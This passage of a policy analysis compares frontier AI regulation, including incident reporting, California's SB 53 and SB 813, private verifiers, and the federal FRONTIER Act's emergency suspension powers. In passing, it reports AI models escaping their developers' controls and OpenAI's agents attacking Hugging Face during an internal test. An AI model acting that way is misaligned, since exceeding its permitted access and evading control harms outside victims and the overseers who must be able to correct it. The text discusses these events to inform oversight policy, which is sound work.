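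These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a concealed breach must rely on general whistleblower law. The narrow definition of an incident also weakens the protection, because an employee who reveals a break-in that the company had no duty to report has not exposed a failure to report. That employee may have to justify the disclosure by pointing to the danger of a catastrophe.

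The EU's AI Office has an anonymous online channel for people who work with model developers. Officials can use it to ask follow-up questions without learning the person's identity. Businesses that build products on another company's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect its developer of breaking the rules. These businesses see how the model behaves with real customers, but they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

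Members of the public can report incidents in all three American states. The victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have its own evidence, which the developer could not edit. However, the state agencies are required to review only developers' reports, and "may" review those from the public. If a model escapes its controls without leaving the developer's systems, employees may be the only witnesses.

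### Whether disclosure is enough

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without halting an economically important technology. This is a reasonable argument while experts disagree about which safety measures work, since a detailed rule might require the wrong ones. Disclosure laws can also make voluntary promises enforceable. California's attorney general need only show that a large developer did not follow its framework, whereas the FTC would have to show that the broken promise misled consumers.

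But officials can learn from disclosures only if they are reasonably complete. The developer decides which risks to assess and is the first to judge whether an incident must be reported. A candid report may lead to an investigation, bad publicity or a delayed release, while a developer that stays silent faces no consequences unless somebody finds out. The developer can also rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient. The state laws allow 30 days to publish and justify the change, so a company could drop a test, release the model and explain afterwards.

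The evidence from 2026 is limited, but it favours the critics. OpenAI reported one attack but not another, and on a narrow interpretation of the AI Act it did not have to report either. Disclosure is useful for learning about companies' ordinary practices, but regulators should not depend on it to reveal what companies most want to hide.

Regulators could encourage companies to report incidents by treating those that do more leniently. Aviation authorities protect people who report incidents from some sanctions, and LawAI suggests a milder version for the EU, in which the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. This might reveal more accidents, but the protection should not cover the carelessness that caused an accident, or a company could escape punishment simply by reporting the accident.

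LawAI also proposes that California define incidents by events that are easy to recognise. Developers would have to report any theft of unreleased weights, any model that gets around its developer's controls and any cyberattack a model carries out on its own, whether or not it causes harm. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including internal ones and those below 10^26 FLOP. The state could demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved and warn other developers confidentially. A company could still conceal an incident, but would find it much harder to argue that it did not have to report it.

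California is considering changes of this kind. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" to shut down a model in an emergency. After the 2026 break-ins, he ordered state agencies to reconsider both ideas and to widen the definition of a reportable incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

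The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, go well beyond disclosure. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Lawmakers would still have to adopt these proposals, and Congress is considering bills that could override state laws on model development. Even if California adopted the proposals, developers would not need the state's permission to start developing a model.

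## Private regulators that companies join by choice

Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors, but those auditors will mostly check whether a company follows its own framework. Under some proposals, private bodies would write the standards as well as check compliance. The government would license these private regulators rather than the AI companies. In several versions, including one that California tried to enact, AI companies could choose whether to submit to regulation at all.

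### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out the idea behind these plans. Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that legislatures cannot turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough. Industry standards bodies can, but they do not answer to voters.

Under one proposal, the government sets the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the field must hire one of them. The regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and can fine them on the government's authority. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcome.

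The regulators compete for clients on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on safety, since each must meet the government's minimum to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark expect this market to attract investment in new tools, such as software that samples a bank's transactions automatically or searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. They doubt that public agencies would develop such tools themselves. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer might satisfy different governments by hiring one regulator, even if they never agreed on common rules.

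The proposal's example for frontier models is biological weapons. The government would set a deadline for every frontier developer to have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would license only testers whose work justified "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make such weapons. The panel would decide what "high confidence" meant in practice, and could replace it with specific measurements as it learned more.

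### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also proposes competing regulators, but developers would choose whether to join. Those that joined would get a safe harbour (legal protection for companies that meet a stated standard) against lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. At the time, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private verification of AI.

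A legislature would first create a commission to license the private bodies. In a federal version, some seats would go to officials with relevant expertise, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress and the president would appoint the other members. The commission could investigate the bodies and revoke their licences, but would have no broad power to make rules. Ball wants it to license several bodies, each with its own standards.

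Ball prefers to regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and any definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. This approach could cover models that a developer uses only internally, which China's filing rules do not cover.

Suppose a developer applies to one of three licensed bodies. The body checks the developer's security, testing and monitoring of customers against its published standards. If the developer does not meet them, the body can refuse a certificate, but it cannot stop the developer from selling its model or applying to another body.

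The developer passes, and a criminal then uses its model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the developer over the model's weak safeguards, and the court dismisses the claim because of the safe harbour. The hospital can still sue the criminal, and the state can prosecute. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The safe harbour would also not cover harm from the developer's own use of the model, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

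A year later, the private body finds in its annual audit that the developer has stopped screening customers' requests for signs of crime, and it withdraws the safe harbour. If another criminal misuses the model, the victims can now sue the developer. The private body monitors the developer, but only a court can order it to pay damages, and only after somebody has suffered harm and proved that the developer was at fault.

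If the private body ignores what it found, the commission can revoke its licence for negligence. All the companies it certified then lose their protection, including those that followed the rules.

The private body's heaviest penalty therefore returns a developer to the ordinary law it would have faced if it had never applied. In the deterrence inequality, F is only the value of the safe harbour, which may be large for a developer that expects many lawsuits but is close to zero for one that expects none.

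### What happened to California's SB 813

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, introduced a bill along these lines in 2025, with Fathom as its sponsor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the original version, which would have required the state's attorney general to approve at least one private body, for three years at a time. The attorney general could not have changed a body's plan for certifying models, and each body would have audited its own independence from the AI industry.

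The bill's legal protection was much wider than the one Ball proposed. It covered businesses that used a certified model as well as the developer, and it applied even if nobody had misused the model. Only intentional misconduct would have removed it.

Business groups and consumer advocates both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise and that terms such as "heightened care" were vague. TechNet, a technology lobby, preferred existing international standards bodies and feared that industry would have too little influence. Trial lawyers and children's advocates objected mainly to the protection from lawsuits. Fathom and 21 individuals supported the bill. A group of academics and other AI experts argued that the technology changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate it. The committee noted that Fathom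 hoped to become one of the approved bodies, so it stood to gain from the bill.

McNerney agreed to weaken the protection, and the committee approved the bill by ten votes to none. More changes followed, and the private bodies became "independent verification organizations" (IVOs).

| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the private bodies | Effect of certification or an audit in court |
|---|---|---|
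| March 2025 | Attorney general | Full defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Court presumes the developer took reasonable care unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | New state commission | No protection listed in the Senate's summary |
| Law signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

By January, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had joined the opponents, and TechNet was now complaining that the plan "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). But the final version passed the Senate 37 to 0, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

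The enacted *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for suspending them. No developer has to hire one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

California can therefore approve expert auditors, but it dropped the main incentive for developers to use them. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The final law leaves developers in roughly that position. They may still want an IVO's approval to reassure customers, and Illinois's compulsory audits could create more work for the same auditors.

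### Verification bills in other states

Connecticut has gone further than California in giving verification a legal effect. From October 2027 to March 2031, a pilot scheme will allow up to five private verifiers to check AI models. A developer can use its verification as evidence if somebody sues over an injury or property damage, but only for the type of harm the verifier checked. According to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier about something important or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The developer cannot use the evidence against the attorney general or a state agency.

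Each prospective verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets that would show success, although Fathom says the state sets the safety goals. The state can reject an application, but a verifier that drafts its own goals has more influence than Hadfield and Clark intended. They wanted elected governments to choose the outcomes because the choice involves values as well as technical knowledge.

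The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders only a feasibility study, due in November 2026. An earlier draft would have had a state agency license the verifiers. A Minnesota bill described by track.mn is closer to Ball's plan. It would create a presumption against liability when a licensed body had verified the model and the injury came from a risk that the body was licensed to check. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would also license verifiers, as would a discussion draft that members of the US House of Representatives released in June 2026.

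### Would developers choose the most lenient regulator?

Ball expects competition among private regulators to keep regulation cheap and encourage experiments. A regulator that tested models with software could win clients from one that relied on slow paperwork, and others could specialise in open-weight models or small companies. A single public agency has less reason to simplify its rules, because companies cannot switch to another regulator.

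However, a developer can also leave a regulator because its tests are too strict. The developer pays for the tests and bears the delays, while other people get most of the benefit of a safer model. The Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom" in which private bodies lower their standards to attract clients. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger and cite the credit-rating agencies, which misjudged the risk of many investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The law protected the agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally supervised them.

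Hadfield and Clark's main safeguard is for the government to measure each regulator's results. This should work for car accidents, which are common enough to count. But suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and a lax regulator's clients have a 3% chance. After five years, the lax regulator would still have an 86% chance of a clean record, compared with 95% for the careful one, so officials could not tell them apart by waiting for disasters. They would have to repeat some of the regulators' tests, which requires the expertise that governments hoped private regulators would provide.

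Ball relies more on revocation. If two developers choose the same lenient regulator and one of them causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and both developers lose their safe harbour. A cautious developer would therefore avoid a regulator known to be lenient. But if a lenient regulator saves a developer $20 million a year and losing the safe harbour would cost it $200 million, the threat works only if the developer expects at least a 10% chance of revocation each year. The probability may be much lower, because Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. Officials may also hesitate to remove the safe harbour from several leading developers at once. Ball supports the idea with a hypothetical example, not with evidence from another industry.

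The evidence is better for assigning regulators at random. In Duflo and colleagues' experiment in Gujarat, a package of changes that included random assignment made auditors more honest. The package also included independent repeat measurements, which gives some support to auditing the regulators as well. Auditors under the old system there knew what the plant wanted even without a fee that depended on the result, so California's ban on fees of that kind will probably not be enough.

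Random assignment would remove much of the competition that Ball and Hadfield and Clark want, since developers could no longer choose the cheapest or fastest regulator. A government could preserve some competition by sending more developers to the regulators whose findings held up best when somebody repeated the tests. But in a voluntary scheme, unlike in Gujarat, a developer that disliked its assigned regulator could leave.

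The small number of frontier developers makes all of this harder. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. If six developers were divided equally among three regulators, each regulator would have two clients and would lose half its business if one left. Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share to protect competition, but these would prevent a regulator from taking on more clients to reduce its dependence on each one.

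Ball also suggests rules to protect the bodies' independence, such as making staff sell their shares in AI companies and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the bodies would still depend on fees from the companies they regulate. The case for competition rests mainly on economic reasoning, while a field experiment supports the worry about lenient inspectors. A government that adopts this model should therefore pay for repeat testing from the start, instead of waiting for the market to expose careless regulators.

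### Who gains and who loses from the liability shield

Ball argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. A person who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks that an AI developer should not have to pay for every crime its customers commit. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money, even if another company was more careless. For example, the Chinese start-up behind the AI agent Manus built it partly on Anthropic's model, so if a business caused harm with the agent, Anthropic would be the easiest target for a lawsuit. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would then set the first safety standards, one case at a time.

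These are good reasons to make liability more predictable, but the comparison with utilities is incomplete. Ball notes that governments regulate many of those industries heavily, and their customers' protection does not depend on a company choosing to join a scheme. Ball also points out that only about half of the money awarded in injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the US scheme for vaccine injuries. But that scheme compensates people without a conventional lawsuit, whereas a safe harbour on its own would block a claim against the developer without compensating the victim.

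The hospital in the earlier example could sue the criminal, but the criminal might be abroad, anonymous or unable to pay. The hospital would then bear the whole loss, even if the developer had been careless, because the safe harbour would cover ordinary negligence. Developers would therefore have less reason to fix weaknesses that their certifiers had missed.

The wider protection in the original SB 813 would have caused more serious problems. The Judiciary Committee imagined a company that put certified self-driving software on the road despite noticing serious safety faults. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee added that businesses would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them would make it harder to deny intent.

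Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the safe harbour to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, a court might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, or the developer might have no protection at all. Victims of the largest disasters could still sue, but even a wealthy developer may be unable to pay for damage on that scale. Developers would not be liable for smaller harms, where the threat of damages works best because they can afford to pay.

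A presumption of reasonable care, like the one in the May 2025 version of SB 813, would be fairer to victims because they could still win with good evidence. But people who sue for negligence usually must prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might change few cases and attract few developers. Ball accepts that some companies would not join with protection this weak. Stronger protection could attract more developers, but it would take rights away from victims.

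### Developers that stay out

A safe harbour appeals most to a large developer with many customers and enough money to be worth suing. It offers little to a company that could not pay damages anyway, as Shavell's work on parties with few assets would predict. Foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts have even less reason to join, as do people who run open-weight models on their own hardware. Careful companies already meet most of the standards and would probably spend the least to qualify, so the scheme may attract the companies that least need oversight.

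Customers could put some pressure on companies that don't join. The Judiciary Committee suggested that businesses, consumers and government buyers might trust a certified model more, and a large buyer could refuse to buy uncertified models. But a developer that keeps its model for internal use has no customers to lose, and Ball's protection would not cover harm from that use.

Ball aims for "a modicum of order" among the leading companies, not complete control. That is a reasonable goal for a scheme that costs the government little, but the scheme cannot replace a licence, because a developer that fails every test can still train and sell models. Compulsory verification, which Hadfield and Clark favour and the FRONTIER Act would introduce at the federal level, would close that gap for developers that officials already know about. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments will need other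 tools to deal with bad actors who use open-weight models.

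## The FRONTIER Act: licensed private verifiers and federal emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is a bill that would require the largest AI developers to hire a private verifier, which California leaves optional. It would also let a federal official suspend a model that poses an imminent danger. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces it to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the two published in June and then split so that each part could go to the right committee.

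### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers by training compute and then by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10^26 FLOP | No minimum | No minimum | Public report on each new model, incident reports |
| Large | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Registration, safety framework, annual audit |
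| Very large | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. About five companies probably belong in the top one.

Under the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, any frontier developer could owe up to $1 million for each day it failed to report an incident, whereas the state laws fine only large developers for hiding one. Developers would have 72 hours to tell the government about stolen weights or loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would probably count as loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the phrase.

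A company moves up a tier only if it passes both the spending and revenue tests. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a framework, an audit or registration. With the same spending and $4 billion in revenue, it would count as large but still not need a verifier. The government could raise the thresholds but not lower them, although better algorithms will probably make dangerous capabilities possible with less than 10^26 FLOP.

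A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system. Large developers would register every year and name their main owners and contacts. A large developer that operated a frontier model without registering would owe $10,000 a day, ten times the penalty in New York and Illinois. As in those states, officials could not reject a registration on the grounds that a model was dangerous.

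The under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas the state laws let each company choose its own commitments. An annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, and the IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough.

### How a verifier wins and loses its licence

An organisation that wanted to become an IVO would send the under secretary a plan. The plan would have to set out:

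- the tests and measurements it would use
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them
- how its methods would keep up with the technology
- who would do the work, including subcontractors, and what qualified them

The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular dangers could advise on the decision.

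The bill also lists findings that would lead to an IVO losing its licence, including a misleading plan, a serious departure from that plan, a loss of independence and obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

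That exception is well designed, because an IVO that keeps quiet about a fault to please its client risks its business and can avoid that risk by putting the fault in writing. But the rule works only if somebody else discovers the fault, and catastrophes are too rare to expose a careless verifier quickly.

The bill makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim can show by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Immunity might attract more verifiers, since few insurers would cover a small organisation against a billion-dollar disaster. But Hadfield and Clark blamed the failures of the credit-rating agencies partly on the same combination of legal protection and weak supervision. The bill gives developers no such immunity, so careless ones could still be sued.

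### What the verifier sees and whom it tells

A very large developer would have to give its IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose narrow rules to protect its secrets, but the IVO would report any serious limit on its access. The assessment would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time so the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain its response to the recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that response was adequate. A redacted version would go on the developer's website. If new evidence undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to say so.

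The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. Such checks were routine in the Gujarat experiment, but the bill leaves them to the under secretary's discretion.

IVOs would gather evidence and pass it to officials, but they could not fine anybody or stop a model. This should make their role easier to defend in court than FINRA's power to expel a firm.

### From an alarm to a federal order

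Suppose an IVO is examining a model that a very large developer uses only inside the company. The IVO finds that the model gives detailed help with a biological weapon and that intruders have reached the servers holding its weights. The table shows one possible course of events under the bill.

| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | IVO | Determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
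| 3 | IVO | Refers the matter to the commerce secretary, at the latest |
| 5 | Commerce secretary | Serves a provisional order suspending use of the model |
| 8 | Commerce secretary | Sends Congress a copy, at the latest |
| 10 | Developer | Applies for a hearing |
| 40 | Commerce secretary | Decides the developer's case, at the latest |
| 45 | Commerce secretary | Issues a final order with a written finding |
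| 46 | Developer | Sues in the federal district court in Washington |
| 56 | Court | Sets a timetable for the case, at the latest |
| 135 | Commerce secretary | Makes a new finding, or the order expires |

The secretary would have to consult the under secretary before acting but would not need the under secretary's agreement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger were too urgent for that, the secretary would have to explain why in writing and give the developer that chance soon afterwards.

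A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. It expires sooner if the secretary decides the developer's case but doesn't issue a final order within a week. At the hearing, the secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. But the secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the first independent review comes from the court.

The court could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. It could overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings for each renewal. The secretary would have to lift an order early if the danger had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it.

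An order would also cover modified versions of the model. Unless the order exempted them, it would cover later models trained largely on the model's outputs too, so a developer could not evade a suspension by copying the model's abilities into a new one.

Breaking an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, which may not be enough by itself to deter a large developer. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns about $55 million a day, so if the suspended model brought in half of that, the developer would earn more by ignoring the order and paying the fine than by complying. However, the bill also provides for court injunctions and, for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison, which executives can't pass on to shareholders as they could a fine.

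### Would it prevent another June letter?

Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have been entitled to a written basis for the June 2026 export order, conditions for ending it and a hearing. Anthropic still might not have reached a court before the order ended, because the order lasted 18 days and a provisional order can last 45 days without ordinary court review.

Under the bill, no federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. A developer could sue to block any order that ignored the rule. But an official could avoid the rule by giving another reason for the restriction. The flaws Fable found were unlikely to kill 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, which is roughly the bill's definition of a catastrophe. The Commerce Department could instead have said it was protecting technology from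 foreign armies. To prevent another June letter, Congress would also have to say whether access to a model counts as an export.

The secretary would have no duty to act on an IVO's warning. Congress would receive copies of the secretary's orders, but the bill does not require anyone to tell it about warnings the secretary ignored. State attorneys general could ask to receive IVO referrals, which would give outsiders some chance of noticing an ignored warning. Ignored warnings matter because an administration could favour a company as easily by leaving its model alone as by suspending a competitor's.

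### Training and release without permission

The bill licenses verifiers, not developers. A company could train a model, use it internally and sell it without approval from an IVO or an official. If the IVO found the company's safeguards inadequate, the company would have to respond in writing and publish a redacted report. The bill's verification rules do not expressly require it to make the recommended corrections.

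The government therefore has few ways to respond to a bad report that doesn't justify an emergency order. For example, an IVO might decide in March that a developer's safeguards were too weak for a model it planned to release in June. Unless the danger was already imminent, the government could do little except demand more assessments and enforce the company's own framework. Fathom (2026) praised the bill but asked for more tools to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

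The bill leaves unclear how close a disaster must be to count as "imminent". It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Because a risk can be present for years before any harm occurs, a determined secretary could suspend a model long before a disaster was close. A developer would argue that "imminent" means the harm itself must be near. Congress could avoid years of litigation by choosing between these meanings now.

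The warning system also covers fewer developers than the emergency power does. The secretary could suspend any frontier developer's model, but only IVOs must warn the secretary, and only the very large developers must have an IVO. For the other developers, the government would rely on companies' own incident reports and tips from the public. The June draft would have protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the FRONTIER Act does not mention them.

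### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO must judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Pesticide regulators make similar comparisons, but they have records of crop yields and poisonings. Nobody has comparable figures for the probability that a new model will help start an epidemic.

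The comparison would be troublesome even with perfect figures. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $60 billion a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing a disaster that costs $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, so the model passes. It would still pass if the developer could remove the danger for $20 million and refused, because the test compares total benefits with total risks and does not measure whether another precaution would be worth its cost. The test also allows a more profitable model to be more dangerous, even though the people who might die in an epidemic may not be the ones who benefit.

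The bill would let applicants propose their own ways of measuring risk, so that methods can develop. The under secretary would approve or reject them, and federal rules would set minimum requirements for every assessment. Fathom likes this combination of one public standard and several competing methods. It is probably wiser than writing today's tests into a statute, but two honest IVOs could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer that could choose between them would prefer the one with the more favourable conclusion. Requiring every precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent would be stricter, and the IVO would not have to estimate a model's total benefit to society.

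### Too few verifiers, chosen by their clients

Few organisations could do this work today. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy framework that a mature system of independent evaluation "does not yet exist". The people best qualified to test frontier models often work for the companies that make them or own shares in those companies. The bill's independence rules are meant to prevent such conflicts of interest.

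The bill deals with the shortage mainly by delaying the duty to hire an IVO, which would begin a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, officials would have until December to write the licensing rules. If they licensed the first IVO in June 2028, developers would have until June 2029 to hire one. That would be a long wait, since developers release new models every few months. An IVO could also hire specialist subcontractors, for example in biology, but would remain responsible for their work.

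A new IVO would have to build its tests and recruit staff before it had any income, then compete for about five clients. It could also lose its licence if it fell behind the technology. These conditions favour a few large verifiers, and the government would hesitate to close one if half the industry depended on it. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. The reports might identify a shortage, but they would not provide funding for new IVOs.

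Each developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it. The bill bars annual auditors from accepting fees that depend on their findings. It requires IVOs to disclose their funding sources, and leaves detailed conflict-of-interest rules for them to the under secretary. Disclosure would not remove an IVO's temptation to be lenient. Anthropic's framework has better remedies. An agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, and a common industry fund could pay them.

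The sponsors answer the worry about incumbents with the system of tiers. Representative Scott Franklin says that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves smaller innovators free to build (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This is mostly convincing, because the heaviest duty falls on the companies that can best afford it. But a growing challenger would have 90 days to hire an IVO after entering the top tier, and if the established companies had already taken up the few verifiers available, it could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to find one. Congress could easily prevent this by extending the deadline whenever no licensed verifier has room.

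### Other ways to examine and block models

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had earlier proposed a licensing body. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would instead create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over material on request, which could include code, training data and weights. Those that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

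Government examiners would have no clients to please, and they could use classified intelligence in their tests. But this bill only requires developers to take part in the tests, not to pass them. A developer could still release a model after an alarming report, unless Congress later gave the government stronger powers.

Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed mandatory government review. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which he and Representative Mike Lawler announced in September 2026, is much milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

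Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending threshold means it would cover a laboratory with huge spending and no sales, which the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier. Each developer would assess its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then publish its own opinion, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

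The framework offers lawmakers a choice of enforcement powers. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release more models until it had corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on the market. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to ask a court to impose these remedies, or to act only on the findings of the risk assessments rather than its own opinion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would accept either a government agency or authorised private organisations as the examiner.

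On 30 November, Amodei published an outline that goes further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.

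The outline would also slow down the use of AI to build better AI. A developer with a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help create the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The developer could still use the model for safety work during that time. This exception would be hard to police because safety work and model development involve the same engineers and much of the same code. Only an evaluator inside the company would have much chance of telling the two kinds of work apart.

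| Proposal | Who examines | Who can block | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVO that the developer chooses | Commerce secretary | Training, release or internal use, if the risk is imminent |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Federal government, through fines | Release by developers that refuse to take part |
| Anthropic's June framework | Independent evaluator, perhaps later a public agency | Public agency, possibly only through a court | Release, and in extreme cases use of released models |
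| Amodei's November outline | Public agencies or licensed private testers, with evaluators inside companies | Regulators | Training, release or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk |

Amodei's outline comes closest to a licence, because regulators could stop an activity before the danger became an emergency. But it doesn't specify the capability thresholds that the whole system depends on.

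Critics also doubt that anyone could apply such thresholds reliably. According to Common Dreams (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers, so official approval might just make reckless development look respectable. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, considers the waiting period too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the required risk reports but expects that an unwilling company could game them. These objections apply at least as strongly to the FRONTIER Act, because its IVOs would need the same tests and could not stop a model themselves.

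### What the companies want

Large developers have reasons to welcome a federal law. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told an industry conference that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Many large developers already follow these practices, so the rules would change their work less than a new rival's. A single national law could also replace several state laws.

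Anthropic's public position is the most detailed and the most disputed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes any reduction in developers' liability. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the company's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only if they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. If Bullock is right, Anthropic lobbied for something much weaker than what Amodei's essay proposes, and supporting a strong bill would be better evidence of the company's intentions than another essay.

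Self-interest does not explain the whole outline. The waiting period would most disadvantage whichever developer had the strongest model, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. The company has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI, although it describes its voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Fathom has an interest too, since it had hoped to become an approved verifier in California. A federal requirement would create a market for verifiers, which California's voluntary law may fail to do.

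### State laws and the bill's prospects

The most contested part of the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The June draft's override was broader but would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date.

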